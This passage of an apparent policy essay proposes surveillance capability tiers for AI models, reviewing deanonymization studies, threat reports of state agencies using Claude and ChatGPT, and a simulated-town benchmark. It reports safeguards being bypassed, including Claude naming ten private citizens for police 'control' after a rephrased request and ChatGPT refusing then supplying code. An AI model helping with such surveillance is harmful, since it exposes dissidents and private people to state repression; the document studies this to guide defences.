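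No team appears to have published a trial like this. The available studies test what models can do alone or whether they agree to help. The agent that Lermen and colleagues ran on Hacker News users did nearly all the searching itself, which suggests that an untrained person could have used it. But the researchers had already turned each user's posts into a tidy profile, which a novice would have to do or get a model to do.

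Anthropic's test is more relevant to a stalker who wants to find someone's home. Its Frontier Red Team gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, drawn from a public dataset collected in 2010. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users (8%) within a kilometre of their estimated home. Most of those 135 had mentioned a campus building, a street or a venue. Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 to luck, so the models located about 6.6% of users from real clues. The best model's median error was 20 kilometres. The models therefore could not have led a stalker to most of the users' homes, at least with one week's posts and the limits Anthropic had placed on the models' searches.

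Models are also fairly willing to help. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance through its public website, and it gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. Sometimes it stated a refusal and then supplied working code. They warn that their prompts are not a representative sample, and they did not test whether the advice would work. A trial would have to find out whether people could use it.

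### What state agencies lack

Anthropic's red team argues that labour costs have long protected people from intelligence agencies, because the data needed to identify them is often free or cheap but searching it is expensive. In one of its evaluations, the median case contained about 37,000 words of social media content. A person would need about 2.5 hours just to read that much, while Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce a full assessment.

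For 100,000 such cases, the reading alone would take people 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. A hundred copies of the model working in parallel would finish in under eight days. An agency that could never have hired enough readers might well be able to pay to run those copies.

A measure of uplift for agencies should therefore count analysts' time:

labour uplift = correct findings per analyst-hour with the model / correct findings per analyst-hour without it

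An analyst who spends ten hours on each case and gets 80% of cases right produces 0.08 correct findings per hour. If a model prepares each case and the analyst spends half an hour checking it, with the same accuracy, the rate is 1.6 per hour and the labour uplift is 20. Once nobody checks individual cases, analyst-hours approach zero and the ratio loses its meaning. The agency's limits are then its data, its computing budget and the number of errors it will accept.

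A sensible threshold for the autonomous tier in surveillance is ongoing analysis of many people with no analyst reviewing each case. Engineers could still build the system, and officials could choose the group to be watched and read the results. The autonomous tier for hacking allows less human help, because the model receives only a goal. Human help matters less in surveillance, since an agency can pay engineers once and then run their system on millions of people.

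### Documented uses of AI models for surveillance

Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that agencies have used models to save analysts' time, but also to make up for missing skills.

The early cases mostly concern building and selling tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI describes an apparent surveillance operation, probably from China, which it named Peer Review. According to Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code*, the users had ChatGPT debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media for anti-Chinese sentiment and calls to protest. They worked manually, during Chinese business hours, and also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents.

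Later that year, OpenAI banned the accounts of two users, one who was planning a "probe" to search social media for political, ethnic or religious content and another who was drafting a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that the first user claimed to be working for a government client, which OpenAI couldn't verify. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had described tactics against dissidents and critics around the world, and OpenAI found online activity that matched some of them. ChatGPT had refused to help this user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

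Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. By then, users were using models to analyse people as well as to write software.

| Operation | What the users had Claude do | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs office | Write dossiers on clergy and members of religious groups | Thousands of investigations a month |
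| Iranian security unit | Analyse social networks and name opposition accounts | 155,216 tweets, 39 accounts named |
| Operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Profile possible informants and translate recruitment messages | Over 100 WhatsApp groups |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Design a phone interception system | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Commercial vendor | Infer people's location, group and politics from posts | Pilot stage, about 25 posts at a time |

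The religious affairs office is the clearest case of saved labour. Anthropic says a single office did work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. It doesn't give the number of staff, but if five people each worked 160 hours in a month and handled 3,000 investigations between them, they would have 16 minutes for each, including the time needed to instruct the model, so they could not check much of what they received.

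Other agencies lacked skills. Mali's intelligence service relied on one consultant, who used Claude as the engineering workforce to build a system that covered all three national mobile operators. The operative who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. My distinction between unskilled stalkers and skilled agencies is therefore too simple. A poorer state may have access to everyone's phone records but lack engineers, and a test of building surveillance software would measure its uplift better than a test of deanonymization.

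All of these users had Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, so an agency can apparently save a great deal of labour with a model far below the top hacking tier. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the labour explanation, though governments may eventually use cheaper surveillance on people they would not have paid an analyst to watch.

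Private criminals also profile people. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report lists a case in which someone used Claude to analyse logs stolen by malware and profile the victims.

The reports don't show how accurate any of this work was. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 39 accounts belonged to opponents of the Iranian government, or how many of the Chinese dossiers contained mistakes. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), by Kate Pundyk, Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab, examines the cases. According to a Chinese-language digest, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), it cautions that Anthropic's report covers only what one company could detect over a short period and doesn't prove that the surveillance led to physical attacks. The cases are good evidence that agencies find models useful, but a developer still needs a test to measure how much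 a new model adds.

### A test on a simulated population

Evaluators can simulate a town instead of watching a real one, which would be unethical, much as they build cyber ranges instead of attacking real companies. Suppose they simulate a year in a town of 10,000 people. The residents write posts and messages, carry phones, visit shops and clinics, make friends and quarrel. Some use several accounts, some change phones, and 200 secretly belong to a banned trade union. The evaluators keep a hidden record of every membership, friendship and account owner.

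The model receives a goal, such as identifying the union's members and finding out where they meet, along with a daily feed of data, tools for storing and searching it, and a fixed budget. It gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct. At the end of each simulated week, it must submit a list of suspected members, with their accounts, their regular meeting places and a confidence score for each name. It can withdraw names it submitted earlier.

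The test should include so much text that reading all of it carefully would be too expensive. If each resident writes 10,000 words in the year, the town produces 100 million words, and the model has to choose whom to examine closely. Evaluators would also run the test with only public posts, then add phone locations, and then add private messages. If coverage barely rises with a newer model but doubles with phone locations, the added data is a larger danger than the improvement in the model.

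The main score would be coverage at 90% precision. A model that correctly names 80 of the 200 members has 40% coverage, and it may wrongly name at most eight of the 9,800 non-members, or less than 0.1% of them.

In a real operation, the agency wouldn't know which confidence score gives 90% precision. Evaluators should therefore choose the confidence cutoff on a practice town and apply it unchanged to a new one. If precision drops to 60% in the new town, they should report the drop, because a real agency could make the same mistake. They also need to test on several towns. Union members know each other, so one lucky find can lead to many others, and results from a single town could make a mediocre model look excellent.

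Scoring over time shows differences that a final score would miss. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
| Q | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |

If we treat each figure as the average coverage for its quarter, both models finish at 40%. But P has exposed members for much longer. Its total is 858 person-months:

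200 × 3 × (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.38 + 0.40) = 858

For Q, the same calculation gives 492. An agency with model P could have questioned or arrested dozens of people before Q found them. New members should also join and old ones leave during the year, so that a model loses coverage if it makes one good list and never updates it.

In a simulation, evaluators know the correct answers, which they wouldn't in real surveillance, so a program can score the lists. But whoever invents the town decides how many clues its residents leave, so 40% coverage doesn't mean that the model would find 40% of a real union's members. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy, especially if the ranking is the same when the models are tested on volunteers' own data. Evaluators should also have several models write the residents' messages, in case a model finds it easier to connect accounts written in its own style.

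### Existing tests and datasets

Anthropic's red team built the closest evaluation with public results. The team generated 200 tasks from two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The simulated people posted on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The models had to link accounts belonging to the same person and sort people into groups such as targets, close associates and bystanders. The team graded tasks as easy, medium or hard based on features such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them.

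Mythos Preview scored highest at linking accounts. A perfect score was very unlikely to be possible because some accounts left too little evidence. The open-weight model Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones, where the data was noisier and the people of interest were more careful. This is a real difficulty gradient for a privacy attack, but only on data from this generator. Anthropic concedes that the posts have repetitive, artificial phrasing, and treats the results as a comparison between models.

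Each task is a bounded file that a model assesses once, so the evaluation doesn't test monitoring over time. Its metric, F1, also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly missed targets or wrongly named bystanders. A model with 90% precision and 45% recall has an F1 of 0.6, and so does one with 45% precision and 90% recall. The first would give an agency a short, reliable list, while the second would find most of the agency's targets, but more than half of the people it named would be bystanders.

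*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) may come closer to the design above. It evaluates language models on crime investigation and surveillance tasks in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania. It also cites SF-LIFE, a large dataset of simulated movements in the San Francisco Bay Area, which could supply another part of an invented population.

Parts of other projects could be reused. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that monitor things over long periods, and includes 100 invented people with consistent identities across ten simulated apps. Its email app contains 260 emails and its chat app 200 messages, which is enough to test an office assistant but too little to represent a population. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) provides synthetic people for privacy tests and lists older tools, such as GeCo, which generates linked personal records with deliberate errors.

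Designers can't simply combine such datasets. *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation* (2026) reviews methods for inventing people's movements, including one whose output resists attempts to infer social relationships. That makes the data safer to share, but in a surveillance test, friends have to meet often enough for an observer to notice.

### An illustrative ladder

The two tiers can become three ordered levels. All the thresholds below are invented to show what kinds of numbers a developer would have to choose.

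| Step | What the model does | Invented threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Individual help | Helps an untrained person identify or locate someone | Untrained people correctly identify 20 percentage points more targets than with search tools |
| Bulk identification | Identifies people across a large pool without case-by-case review | 25% recall at 90% precision among 100,000 accounts, of which 1% have a match, for under $10 per match |
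| Population monitoring | Keeps track of a group within a population without case-by-case review | 30% coverage at 90% precision, maintained for six simulated months |

Developers have evidence of what agents can do, but apparently no trial of how much agents help untrained individuals. They would have to choose the size of the uplift, the time allowed, how much participants know about the target, and how many false accusations to tolerate. As with hacking, they could first check whether an agent can do the tasks alone. If it can, the trial might be unnecessary.

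Bulk identification has the best evidence. With 89,000 candidates, the attack that Lermen and colleagues built had more than twice the recall that the invented threshold requires, at the same precision. But every target in that test had a true match, while the threshold assumes that only one in 100 does. The evidence still lacks a test with enough accounts that have no match. A developer would have to choose the pool size, the share of targets with a match, the precision, the recall and the price. The price needs a date because it will probably fall.

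Evidence for population monitoring comes mostly from the threat reports and tests on single cases. Agencies are clearly running daily monitoring with AI models, but nobody outside them seems to know its coverage or precision. Besides the coverage and duration, a developer would have to choose the size of the town, the data available, the share of people in the target group, and how much human checking to allow. A system would still count as autonomous if an analyst audits one case in 1,000, but not if the analyst reads every second case and so is still doing the job.

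The steps are ordered by how many people a user could expose, not by harm to each victim. A stalker who finds one woman's address may do her more harm than an agency does to most people in its files. A model may also reach the steps out of order, because one that can cover a large forum may still fail to find one careful person. Developers should therefore test each step separately and choose safeguards to suit it. For individual help, the model might refuse to locate private people. For the other two steps, the developer might check who is running very large jobs and why.

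### Published proposals

No developer appears to have published a capability tier for surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy bans surveillance without consent, but that rule governs what customers may do and applies however capable the model is.

According to the digest of their commentary, Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression, in which governments threaten critics abroad, as its own category of threat. Companies would look for combinations of tasks, such as monitoring a community, locating its members, inferring their politics and listing their weaknesses. Any one of these could be innocent, but together they suggest that a government agency is at work. The proposal falls between a usage rule and a tier. It concerns detecting misuse and sets no threshold for how capable a model must be before a company has to look.

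Existing surveillance benchmarks mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Hussain and Vincent describe SocialHarmBench, which has 585 prompts in seven political and social categories, including surveillance. Refusal tests can show whether a safeguard works, but a model that refuses everything today may comply after a jailbreak, and the damage then depends on how capable it is.

### Objections to surveillance tiers

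Any cutoff for coverage may be arbitrary, because coverage has no natural threshold. But the companies' hacking tiers are just as vague about how much help is "meaningful" and how many successes are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 0% on setting numerical thresholds for its warning signs. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI in general, or how to set them.

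Developers could make a surveillance cutoff less arbitrary by tying it to human labour. They might set the threshold at the point where one analyst with the model can cover as many people, at the same precision, as 100 analysts without it. The choice of 100 is still partly arbitrary, but legislators and the public can understand it and argue about whether a police force should have the equivalent of 100 times its staff. I think developers should still set a number and, because it is partly arbitrary, publish their reasoning for it.

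The complaint that analysing text is too ordinary to restrict is harder to answer. Companies summarise customers' posts, journalists trace anonymous accounts and researchers map social networks. Anthropic's cases show how little an individual request may reveal. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of their surveillance software. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese police. When the user rephrased the request, Claude named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring.

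A tier could apply to large jobs and suspicious combinations of tasks rather than to single requests, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a million accounts analyse social media posts and 100 of them belong to surveillance operations. A detector that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 surveillance accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to surveillance operations. A company could reasonably have staff review 1,090 accounts, but it shouldn't ban them automatically. It would also be monitoring its own customers to prevent surveillance, which would itself intrude on their privacy.

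For this reason, a surveillance tier can't rely on blocking nearly as much as a hacking tier does. It could still require a developer to verify large customers, keep records of bulk jobs and warn the platforms whose data the model can exploit.

States can also run their own models. Mali's surveillance platform was designed with Claude and runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but left the platform running. Much of the code for the Peer Review tool appears to have come from an open version of a Meta model. Klein told Axios that some users move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards become too inconvenient. They may not lose much by switching. In Anthropic's test, the open model Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of photographs within a kilometre of the right spot, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview.

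This weakens the case for restricting population monitoring more than the case for restricting individual help. A state can buy computers and hire someone to run an open model, but many stalkers will use whatever chatbot is on their phone. Refusals can still matter to states while a system is being built. The consultant in Mali depended on Claude for engineering and might have needed more time or more colleagues without it.

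Developers of open models have the most to gain from testing early, because they can't withdraw a model after release. If a developer found that its next model could monitor a simulated town, it could still decide not to publish the weights. If it published them anyway, forums and phone companies would at least learn from the result how much their stored data could reveal, and they could delete some of it before an agency asked for a copy.
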